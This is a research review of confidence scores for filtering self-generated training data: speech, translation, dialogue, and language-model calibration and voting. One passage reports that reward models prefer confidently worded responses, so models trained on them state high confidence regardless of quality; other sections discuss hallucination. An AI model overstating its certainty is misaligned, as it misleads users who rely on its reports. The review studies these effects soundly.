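They also used correct transcripts to simulate a perfect filter, which removed every wrong word and no correct ones. On 15.5 hours of speech, the error rate was 28.50% with the real filter, 27.35% with the perfect filter and 24.55% with full correct transcripts. Better confidence scores could therefore have lowered the error rate by about one point. The other 2.8 points required correcting the words that the recognizer got wrong, which a filter can only delete.

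Grézl and Karafiát (2013), in *Semi-Supervised Bootstrapping Approach for Neural Network Feature Extractor Training*, also used confidence to choose training segments, in this case for neural networks that supplied features to a conventional speech recognizer. This recovered 40–55% of the performance gap between training on partly and fully transcribed data.

### Average scores for neural transcripts

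Later recognizers used a single network that writes the transcript token by token. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019) trained a first model on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, then had it transcribe either 360 hours of clean speech or 500 hours of noisy speech. They scored each transcript by the mean log probability of its tokens.

Two more rules filtered out failures typical of such networks. One removed transcripts in which any four-token phrase appeared more than twice, a sign that the network was looping. The other removed recordings for which the search never reached a complete transcript.

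On clean speech, these rules removed 1.8% of the data. Also dropping the 10% with the lowest scores cut the word error rate by a relative 5.2% compared with no filtering. On noisy speech, dropping 60% worked best and cut the error rate by 22.7%. Dropping more than this made the remaining transcripts more accurate but the recognizer trained on them worse, as in the German experiments.

Kahn and colleagues got much of the improvement by combining the recognizer with a language model trained separately on the text of books. The recognizer alone produced transcripts with 14.45% of words wrong. Adding the language model and a more careful search reduced this to 8.25%. A new recognizer trained on the better transcripts had an error rate of 9.55% on clean speech, compared with 12.27% for one trained on the worse transcripts.

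Jin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Filter and Evolve*, left out the language model and relied on the recognizer's own scores. Their recognizer, based on Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, divides a recording into short frames and computes a score for every character at each frame, plus one for a "blank" that stands for no new character. A program then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. The confidence score averages the highest value at each frame:

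$$S(X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{v} C_{v,t}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames and $C_{v,t}$ is the network's score for character $v$ at frame $t$. The printed formula has "argmax" where the accompanying description requires the maximum. The thresholds are negative, so $C$ presumably holds log-probabilities, and the best threshold, −0.05, then corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.95 per frame. Blanks and repeats count as much in this average as the frames that settle a letter.

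| Training data | Error, clean speech | Error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 10 transcribed hours only | 11.10% | 17.60% |
| Plus 90 hours, no filter | 7.92% | 14.10% |
| Plus 90 hours, score filter | 7.67% | 13.86% |
| Plus 90 hours, score filter at its best threshold | 7.47% | 12.93% |
| Plus 90 hours, filter that uses correct transcripts | 7.55% | 13.54% |

Most of the gain came from the pseudo-labels themselves, and the filter added little. With 100 transcribed and 860 untranscribed hours, it lowered the error only from 5.15% to 5.10% on clean speech and from 10.86% to 10.84% on noisy speech. Jin and colleagues compared thresholds on the test set, which makes the best one look better than it is. That threshold even gave a lower error than the filter that used correct transcripts, so some of the differences are probably chance.

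### Keeping the top half of dialogue states

A booking assistant has to turn a conversation into a list of what the user wants, such as "hotel area: north; people: 7". This list is the dialogue state. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training with Purpose Preserving Augmentation Improves Few-shot Generative Dialogue State Tracking*, had a small language model, T5-small, write it as text. They scored each state by the average softmax value of its tokens:

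$$S(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the state and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. This is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, whereas the mean logprob is the logarithm of their geometric mean.

In each round, the model labelled the unlabelled conversations, and the highest-scoring half was added to the training set. A second model also trained on altered copies in which a program had replaced words that did not appear in the state. This is like distorting an image while keeping its label, and it works here because the state shows which words must stay.

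With 10% of the data labelled, the share of turns for which the whole state was correct was as follows:

| Pseudo-labels kept in each round | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (labelled data only) | 40.98% |
| Random half | 43.08% |
| All | 43.56% |
| Top 20% | 43.41% |
| Top 50% | 44.09% |
| Top 80% | 43.10% |

Keeping the top half did about half a point better than keeping everything, but keeping the top 80% did worse than both. That is hard to explain if the filter has a steady effect, so the half-point difference may be noise.

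Lee and colleagues also tried scoring each state by the probability of its most probable token. Accuracy fell to 42.67%, below the 43.39% they got with a randomly chosen token. Slot names and colons have high probabilities whatever the user said, so the highest probability in a state is almost useless for judging whether the state is right.

### How length and single errors distort the score

Summing logprobs can severely penalize long sequences. Suppose every token in two transcripts has a probability of 0.95. The product is 0.77 for a transcript of 5 tokens and 0.08 for one of 50. A filter that used the sum would therefore select mostly short utterances for the training set.

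Translation researchers met the same problem when choosing among candidate translations of one sentence. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, list three common corrections to the summed logprob $s$ of an output with $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{s}{m}, \qquad s \Big/ \left(\frac{5+m}{6}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad s + \gamma m$$

The first is the mean logprob. The second comes from Google's translation system, and the third adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ for each token. Murray and Chiang tuned $\gamma$ on about 1,000 sentences with known translations, and the best value ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 depending on the languages and the search settings. Unlike the mean, the reward therefore needs labelled data and must be tuned again for each model.

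However, averaging can hide a single token that makes the whole sequence wrong. Suppose a dialogue state has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one, the word "north" where the user asked for the south, has 0.05. Its average softmax value is 0.94. A correct state whose 20 tokens all have a probability of 0.9 scores only 0.90, so the filter ranks the wrong state higher.

The mean logprob does better here, because the logarithm of 0.05 is a large negative number. The geometric means are 0.85 for the wrong state and 0.90 for the correct one. But a single low-probability token counts less in a longer output. If the wrong state has 50 tokens, 49 of them at 0.99, its geometric mean rises to 0.93 and it ranks first again.

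One remedy is to act on individual tokens instead of whole outputs. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Alternative Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition*, flagged transcript tokens whose confidence fell below a threshold. Their training objective allowed other tokens at those positions and used the rest of the transcript as usual. This avoids discarding a whole transcript for one mistake, but it still depends on the wrong tokens having low confidence.

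### Bad outputs with high probability

All of these filters assume that, among outputs of similar length, a more probable one is usually better. Translation offers a direct test, because a program can search for the model's most probable output. The usual method, beam search, extends a fixed number of promising partial translations (the beam size) one token at a time. A larger beam finds translations with higher probability, but beyond a certain size the translations get worse.

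Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with exact search. Every added token lowers the summed logprob, so their program could abandon any partial translation that already scored below a finished one without missing the best one. When they used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, the most probable output was the empty translation for 51.8% of them.

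As a result, exact search scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a human translation. Beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3, partly because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was nearly always empty. A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

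In an example from Murray and Chiang, the model gave the empty translation of a sentence a logprob of −10.1, a probability of about 1 in 24,000. The model had learned that stopping immediately is almost always wrong. But a 20-token translation with a probability of 0.6 per token would have a logprob of −10.2, so it would score lower than the empty one. To avoid this, the model would have to give stopping at the first token a lower probability than the entire correct translation.

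Dividing a translation's score by its length eliminates the empty translations but doesn't fully solve the problem. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search reached 27.2 BLEU without the division and 36.4 with it, while ordinary beam search reached 37.0 without it. The translations with the best average score were the right length, but slightly worse than those beam search found using the undivided score.

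In longer, freer text, repetitive output can receive a high probability score. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, continue 5,000 passages from the web. Beam search produced text with a perplexity of 1.48, against 12.38 for the human originals, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 0.68 and 0.08 per token. Yet 28.94% of the beam-search passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of the human ones.

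Each time a phrase repeats, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, so repetition raises the average score. If a sentence of ten tokens has a probability of 0.3 per token and four repeats follow at 0.95 per token, the geometric mean rises from 0.30 to 0.75. A separate rule against repeated phrases, like the one Kahn and colleagues used, is therefore useful alongside a filter based on mean logprob.

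Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to fix this. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) points to a more tractable cause of repetitive output, which is repetition in the training text. It found a strong correlation between the two across five datasets, and a change to training that reduced the effect of repeated words made loops much rarer.

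A filter ranks outputs that the model has already produced, few of which are empty, rather than searching for the most probable output. But a developer who samples many answers to one prompt and keeps the most probable is doing a crude search, which gets closer to an exact search as the number of samples grows.

### One meaning, many wordings

Token probabilities belong to strings of text, and several strings can express the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how these wordings, or surface forms, compete for a total probability of 1. One example asks what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which is not an option, is a more common way to give much the same answer and takes probability from it. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then get a higher probability than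 the correct one.

Small changes in wording have large effects on a sequence's probability. Among reasons why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a logprob of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second was roughly 55 times less probable.

This affects a self-training filter even when there is no list of options. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to the correct country, split equally between "USA", "United States" and "the US", so each string gets 0.3. On another question, it gives 0.6 to a wrong answer that has only one common form. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the wrong answer and drops all three versions of the right one. Avoiding this requires a program that groups answers by meaning.

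For multiple-choice questions, Holtzman and colleagues divided the probability of each option by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as the word "because". This corrects for options that are rare in any context. The method gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5% to 86.7% of the test sets, depending on model size. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length may work partly for the same reason, since longer phrases tend to be rarer.

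Their evidence that competition was the cause is weaker. They reversed one test so that every option led to the same final sentence, leaving only one wording to score. Ranking by plain probability should then have improved, but it improved for only four of the eight model sizes and got worse for three.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition can change a model's choice. If the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the next 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, the total would be 0.45 and the first would still win. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. This remedy is not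 available for open questions, which have no list of options to put in the prompt.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A low probability can mean that several answers are acceptable or that the model does not know the answer. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, call the first data uncertainty and the second knowledge uncertainty. To separate them, they trained several copies of a model from different random starts and compared their predictions. With $M$ copies, whose distributions $p_m$ have the average $\bar p$,

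$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{data}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ measures how much the copies disagree. Suppose two copies choose between two words. If both give each word 0.5, the total is 0.69, all of it data uncertainty. If one copy gives the first word 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 0.69. But each copy alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so 0.64 of the total is knowledge uncertainty, allowing for rounding.

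Malinin and Gales tested how well such scores rank outputs by quality, on a scale where 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. The mean logprob of the output scored 66–72% for speech and 39–46% for translation. Unlike a recording, which has one correct transcript, a sentence has many good translations. Part of the gap comes from how quality was measured, because BLEU gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

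Entropy did much worse than the mean logprob on English-to-German translation (28% against 46%) because it counts words the model could have written but didn't, and in translation many of these are harmless alternatives.

A more serious failure occurred with unfamiliar input. When Malinin and Gales gave the English-to-German models sentences in French or German, the models often copied them to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore usually lower for these sentences than for normal English ones. Using it to detect foreign input gave an AUROC of 0.22 for French and 0.35 for German, worse than guessing. A measure of disagreement between the models reached 0.80 and 0.89.

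Unlabelled web text will contain some sentences in the wrong language, and a token-probability filter would tend to keep their copied "translations". Disagreement could catch these copies, but it was a poorer guide to ordinary translation errors, at 29% against 46% for the mean logprob. It also required ten trained translation models instead of one.

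## Why token probability tracks correctness in language models, and how post-training weakens the link, 2020 to 2026

The probabilities of current language models still carry information about correctness, but most of it concerns how hard the question is and little concerns the particular answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured the two separately on five open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The questions came from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each score, they computed how often a correct answer outranked a wrong answer to the same question. They also computed how often, of two questions, the one the model got right more often had the higher average score. Chance is 0.5 in both columns:

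| Score, averaged over the whole response | Right above wrong, same question | Easier above harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Logprob of the most probable token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The logit gap is the difference between the logits of the most probable token and the twentieth. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, here using only the top 20 tokens. The measure in the last row is the closest to the mean logprob, and differs from it only where the program sampled a token other than the most probable one. This measure is only slightly better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same question.

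The last two scores may do worse because probabilities close to 1 have little room to vary. If the top probability rises from 0.999 to 0.99999 and 19 other tokens share the remainder equally, the top token's logprob changes by only 0.001, while the logit gap grows from 9.9 to 14.5. Results also varied by model. On the same-question test, the logit gap scored 0.674 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

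Many tests pool the answers to all questions, which hides this weakness. With pooled answers, the logit gap had an AUROC of 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer came from different questions. A self-training filter with one answer per question can use that ranking, although it will favour easy questions.

### Why predicting text calibrates a model

Nothing in the pre-training objective refers to truth. It adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, which is the negative logprob of the token that actually comes next, averaged over a huge body of text. Suppose a context continues with word A in a share $q$ of cases and with word B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, the expected loss and its slope are

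$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest exactly at $p = q$. With $q = 0.7$, the expected loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$, 0.76 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. The property also holds for a whole vocabulary, where predicting $p$ instead of the true distribution $q$ adds $\sum_v q_v \ln(q_v/p_v)$ to the expected loss, a term that is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

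No real network reaches this minimum, but a model can be calibrated without reaching it. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Lowering those probabilities to 60% would cut the loss by about 0.02 per question, and a large network can easily learn such a simple correction. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pre-training finds all the easy corrections, but have only partial proofs of this.

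Their argument applies to the meaning of answers as well as to single tokens. The probability that a model answers "Paris" in some form is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that mean Paris. The network can correct that sum only if it can estimate it before writing the first word. It can plausibly do this for the name of a capital city, but much less plausibly for the result of a long calculation.

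Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence score. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models (those with only pre-training) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

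### From what text says to what is true

Training with log loss calibrates a model's token probabilities to how often each token comes next in the training text. Correct answers usually get higher probabilities as a result, because correct sources agree while errors vary. If 80 of 100 documents give the right year for a battle and the other 20 give assorted wrong years, a model trained on them should give the right year a probability of about 0.8 and each wrong year only a few hundredths.

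A language model can assign high probability to a wrong answer when many writers make the same mistake, or when one phrase is far more common than another. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a question about the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose "Presley". The correct answer was "Perkins", but "Presley" follows "Elvis" far more often in ordinary text. A filter based on token probability tends to keep such errors.

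The argument also works best when the answer has one short form, because surface form competition lowers the probability of any single wording.

### Multiple-choice calibration and P(True)

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2, three strong models of the time, were well calibrated on question answering, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

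In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) got much better results with larger models and a different question format. They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, as well as exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and three other sets. Each prompt labelled the options with letters, such as (A) and (B), so that a single token gave the answer and differences in wording played no part. The researchers sorted the probabilities of all the options into ten equally large groups and compared each group's average with the share of its options that were correct.

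The largest models came close to perfect calibration, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration error fell with model size in almost every case, and worked examples in the prompt reduced it further. Nakkiran and colleagues later found no such effect of size in base models. These results may differ because small models have trouble matching a letter to the option it stands for, which they don't have to do when they write the answer out.

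Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, in which the model must write out the chosen option in full. It also worsened when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. The models' ability to weigh listed options against one another did not mean they could judge each option independently.

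Open questions have no list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its own answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability of the "True" option as a confidence score, which they named P(True). The score depends on a single token, whatever the answer's length or wording, but it requires a second run of the model and still needs access to token probabilities.

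Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Without worked examples, the scores clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, though the examples did less to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

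Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong than a large model's own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are necessarily ones it rates as plausible.

In another experiment, they trained each model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on the missing-word task. This predictor estimates how hard a question is for the model, so it cannot rank two answers to the same question.

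The mean logprob of an answer also partly separated right answers from wrong ones, on both trivia and programming. Kadavath and colleagues used the mean rather than the sum because harder programming problems need longer solutions, so a sum would have mixed up length with correctness. They also acknowledged that their analysis did not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

### What post-training does to the probabilities

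The *GPT-4 Technical Report* plotted the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU against its accuracy, before and after post-training. The pre-trained model's confidence generally matched how often it was right, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. The two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so post-training seems to have changed the probabilities more than the model's ability to find the right answer.

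Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Neither objective is a proper scoring rule.

In a simplified case, a model answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If A is correct in a share $q$ of the questions that look alike to the model, the expected reward is

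$$R(p) = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The expected reward is a straight line in $p$ with slope $2q - 1$, so it is highest at $p = 1$ whenever $q$ is above one half. With $q = 0.7$, the expected reward per question is 0.58 for a calibrated model and 0.70 for one that always answers A.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of A against B by $e^{(2q-1)/\beta}$, where $q$ is the probability that A is right and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is right 70% of the time goes from a probability of 0.7 to 0.99. In this idealized case, answers that are more likely to be right still get higher probabilities. But the probabilities all end up close to 1, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable but doesn't affect a rule that keeps the top half.

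Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models seemed very badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature change could not undo.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o and 25.2% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO. Using a pre-trained model as a reference reduced these errors to 7.0% and 5.4% and required no labeled answers.

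Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. Calibration therefore worsened most at the stage where training stopped using a proper scoring rule such as log loss.

Human preferences may add another bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added made-up confidence scores to responses from a standard test of reward models. Given two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response as inferior. Training on such a reward teaches a model to state high confidence whether or not its answer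 is good.

Leng and colleagues corrected this by training the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error of a Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. But these experiments concern the confidence a model states in words, so they are only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

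Distorted token probabilities are easy to spot in tasks with a known correct distribution. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-2-13B-chat had to name a random number from 1 to 10. The model gave 5 a probability of more than 60% instead of the correct 10%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also cite findings that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure but simulate the coin with token probabilities that do not match it.

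Token probabilities can still track correctness after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time. Because this comparison is between two different models, it cannot show how post-training affected either.

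### Calibration and hallucination

If pre-training produces well-calibrated models, it may seem odd that they state falsehoods so fluently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that calibration and hallucination go together. They start by turning a base model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible but wrong statements. They imagine testing it on a mixture of half true statements from the training distribution and half randomly chosen errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

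$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output that lie above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the log loss when one rescales the probabilities above the threshold, so $\delta$ should be near zero after successful pre-training.

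The classifier works like a self-training filter with a fixed threshold. Rearranged, the inequality implies that if a calibrated model generates errors 10% of the time and wrong statements vastly outnumber right ones, the filter misclassifies at most about 5% of the mixture. This figure overstates how well the filter would work in self-training, because the wrong half of the mixture consists of random errors, while a self-training filter has to catch the errors the model itself tends to produce, which have higher probabilities.

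Birthdays are the standard example of facts with no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

These errors should be easy for a filter to remove. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so any date it writes would have a low score. The theorem sets a minimum error rate for calibrated models, but it doesn't rule out using their probabilities to find the errors.

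Kalai and colleagues give a separate reason why hallucinations survive post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

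Their inequality implies that a model that makes no errors cannot be calibrated, but giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied this in an earlier version of the framework, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024. They found that a model hallucinates only if it produces statements outside its training data, which they call innovation, and that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' example of a system that never hallucinates fits this result. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise answers "I don't know".

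Both results depend on strong simplifications. In the 2024 framework, a statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training data, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can compute a sum that was not in its training data. Calibration in the 2025 inequality is a weak condition, since $\delta$ measures it at only one threshold. A model that gave every possible string the same probability would satisfy it perfectly, but its probabilities would be useless as a confidence score.

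### Near-certainty at the end of a reasoning chain

Reasoning models add a problem that would remain even with perfect calibration. A token probability depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. Once the chain has said "so the total is 42", the probability of 42 in the final answer is close to 1, because the model only has to repeat it. The probability of the answer $a$ given the question $x$ alone is a sum over all the chains $r$ that the model might have written:

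$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

The final token's probability is only the last factor, for one chain. Suppose six of ten sampled chains conclude 42 and four conclude 36, and the model assigns each chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99 once the reasoning is written. Those final-token probabilities do not distinguish the two answers. Self-consistency distinguishes them because it estimates the whole sum, giving 0.6 for 42 and 0.4 for 36.

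*TERMINATOR* (2026) measured self-certainty along many reasoning chains and aligned the chains at the point where the final answer first appeared. Self-certainty spiked consistently at that point and showed no consistent pattern elsewhere, but the measurement did not compare right answers with wrong ones.

When Zhou and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the logit gap on the answer tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.633, slightly better than the 0.615 for the whole response. Small differences in near-certainty therefore still carry a little information about correctness.

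Long reasoning also weakens the link between calibration and pre-training, because a model usually cannot predict its conclusion before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, but well calibrated when they answered immediately. On school problems, the base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, because the most common of 50 sampled answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of them. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were overconfident on harder problems.

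Averaging over the whole chain avoids relying on the last token, but it includes thousands of tokens that have little to do with correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher certainty than ordinary words in all five models. When a word was split into several tokens, the later tokens also had higher certainty than the first, since they often just complete the spelling. A response with more formulas can therefore get a higher average because of its style. Leaving out the later tokens of words did not consistently improve the ranking.

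Length can distort the score as well. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined a popular method called DeepConf, which averages self-certainty over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the chain's score. Mallappa generated 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well several scores separated right from wrong answers to the same problem:

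| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, school problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Chain length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed average, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens worked at least as well as the confidence score, and once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. This is partly because self-certainty drifts slowly up and down along a chain, so a longer chain has more opportunities to reach a low point. Within single chains, the lowest average fell by 0.74 on competition problems as the chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removed the drift but kept the same values, the lowest average fell by only 0.15.

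The test used one small model, and only 31 competition problems and 96 school problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results are still a good reason to compare any confidence score for reasoning chains with the length of the chain alone.

On school problems, wrong chains had slightly more words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which reasoning models often use when they begin to reconsider a step. There were 7.7 such words per thousand tokens in wrong chains and 6.9 in right ones. Self-certainty dropped sharply at these words and took about 50 tokens to recover. The drop looked the same in right and wrong chains.

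The result also depends on where in the chain confidence is measured. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty about as well as longer stretches did, but gave almost no indication of which of several answers was right, because that information was concentrated near the end.

One method sampled answers to each question until 32 had passed a certainty threshold on their first 1,000 tokens, or until it had sampled 256 in all. It then used the last 500 tokens of each answer to weight that answer's vote. Compared with a plain majority vote over 256 answers, this generated 82% less text and raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. The hardest questions received more answers on average than the easiest. When every question received 256 answers, weighting the votes raised accuracy by one percentage point on average, but made no difference for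 GPT-OSS-20B.

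## Language models filtering their own training data, 2022 to 2026

Majority voting is the most common way to filter training data that a language model generates itself. A program samples several solutions to the same question and keeps those that reach the most common answer. The share of solutions that reach this answer is a confidence score called self-consistency, which can be computed from the text alone. Several groups have tried to improve on voting by using token probabilities, mostly with small gains.

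### Weighting votes by probability

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the vote as a way to answer questions, with no training involved. They tested it on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, sampling 40 solutions to each problem. They also tried letting more probable solutions count for more:

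| How the program chose the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, most probable token at each step | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Plain majority vote | 74.4% | 86.6% |
| Votes weighted by geometric mean token probability | 74.1% | 86.8% |
| Votes weighted by the probability of the whole solution | 59.9% | 76.2% |
| Highest average geometric mean, ignoring the number of votes | 22.1% | 40.5% |

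Weighting by the geometric mean made almost no difference because the weights were almost equal. Wang and colleagues found that the solutions were "similarly likely" under the model, and that its probabilities did not distinguish well between right and wrong ones. Suppose two solutions of 100 tokens have geometric means of 0.90 and 0.88. Their weights differ by about 2%, so each counts as roughly one vote. But the probabilities of the whole texts differ by a factor of 9.5, so weighting by those can let one solution outvote nine others for reasons that have little to do with the answer.

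The last row of the table is the hardest test of token probability because it divides each answer's total weight by its number of votes, leaving only the average confidence of its solutions. A wrong answer that appeared once, in a slightly more fluent solution, can then beat a right answer that appeared thirty times. This rule did much worse than taking a single solution. On a GPT-3 model, picking the one sample with the highest log probability did improve accuracy, but by much less than voting.

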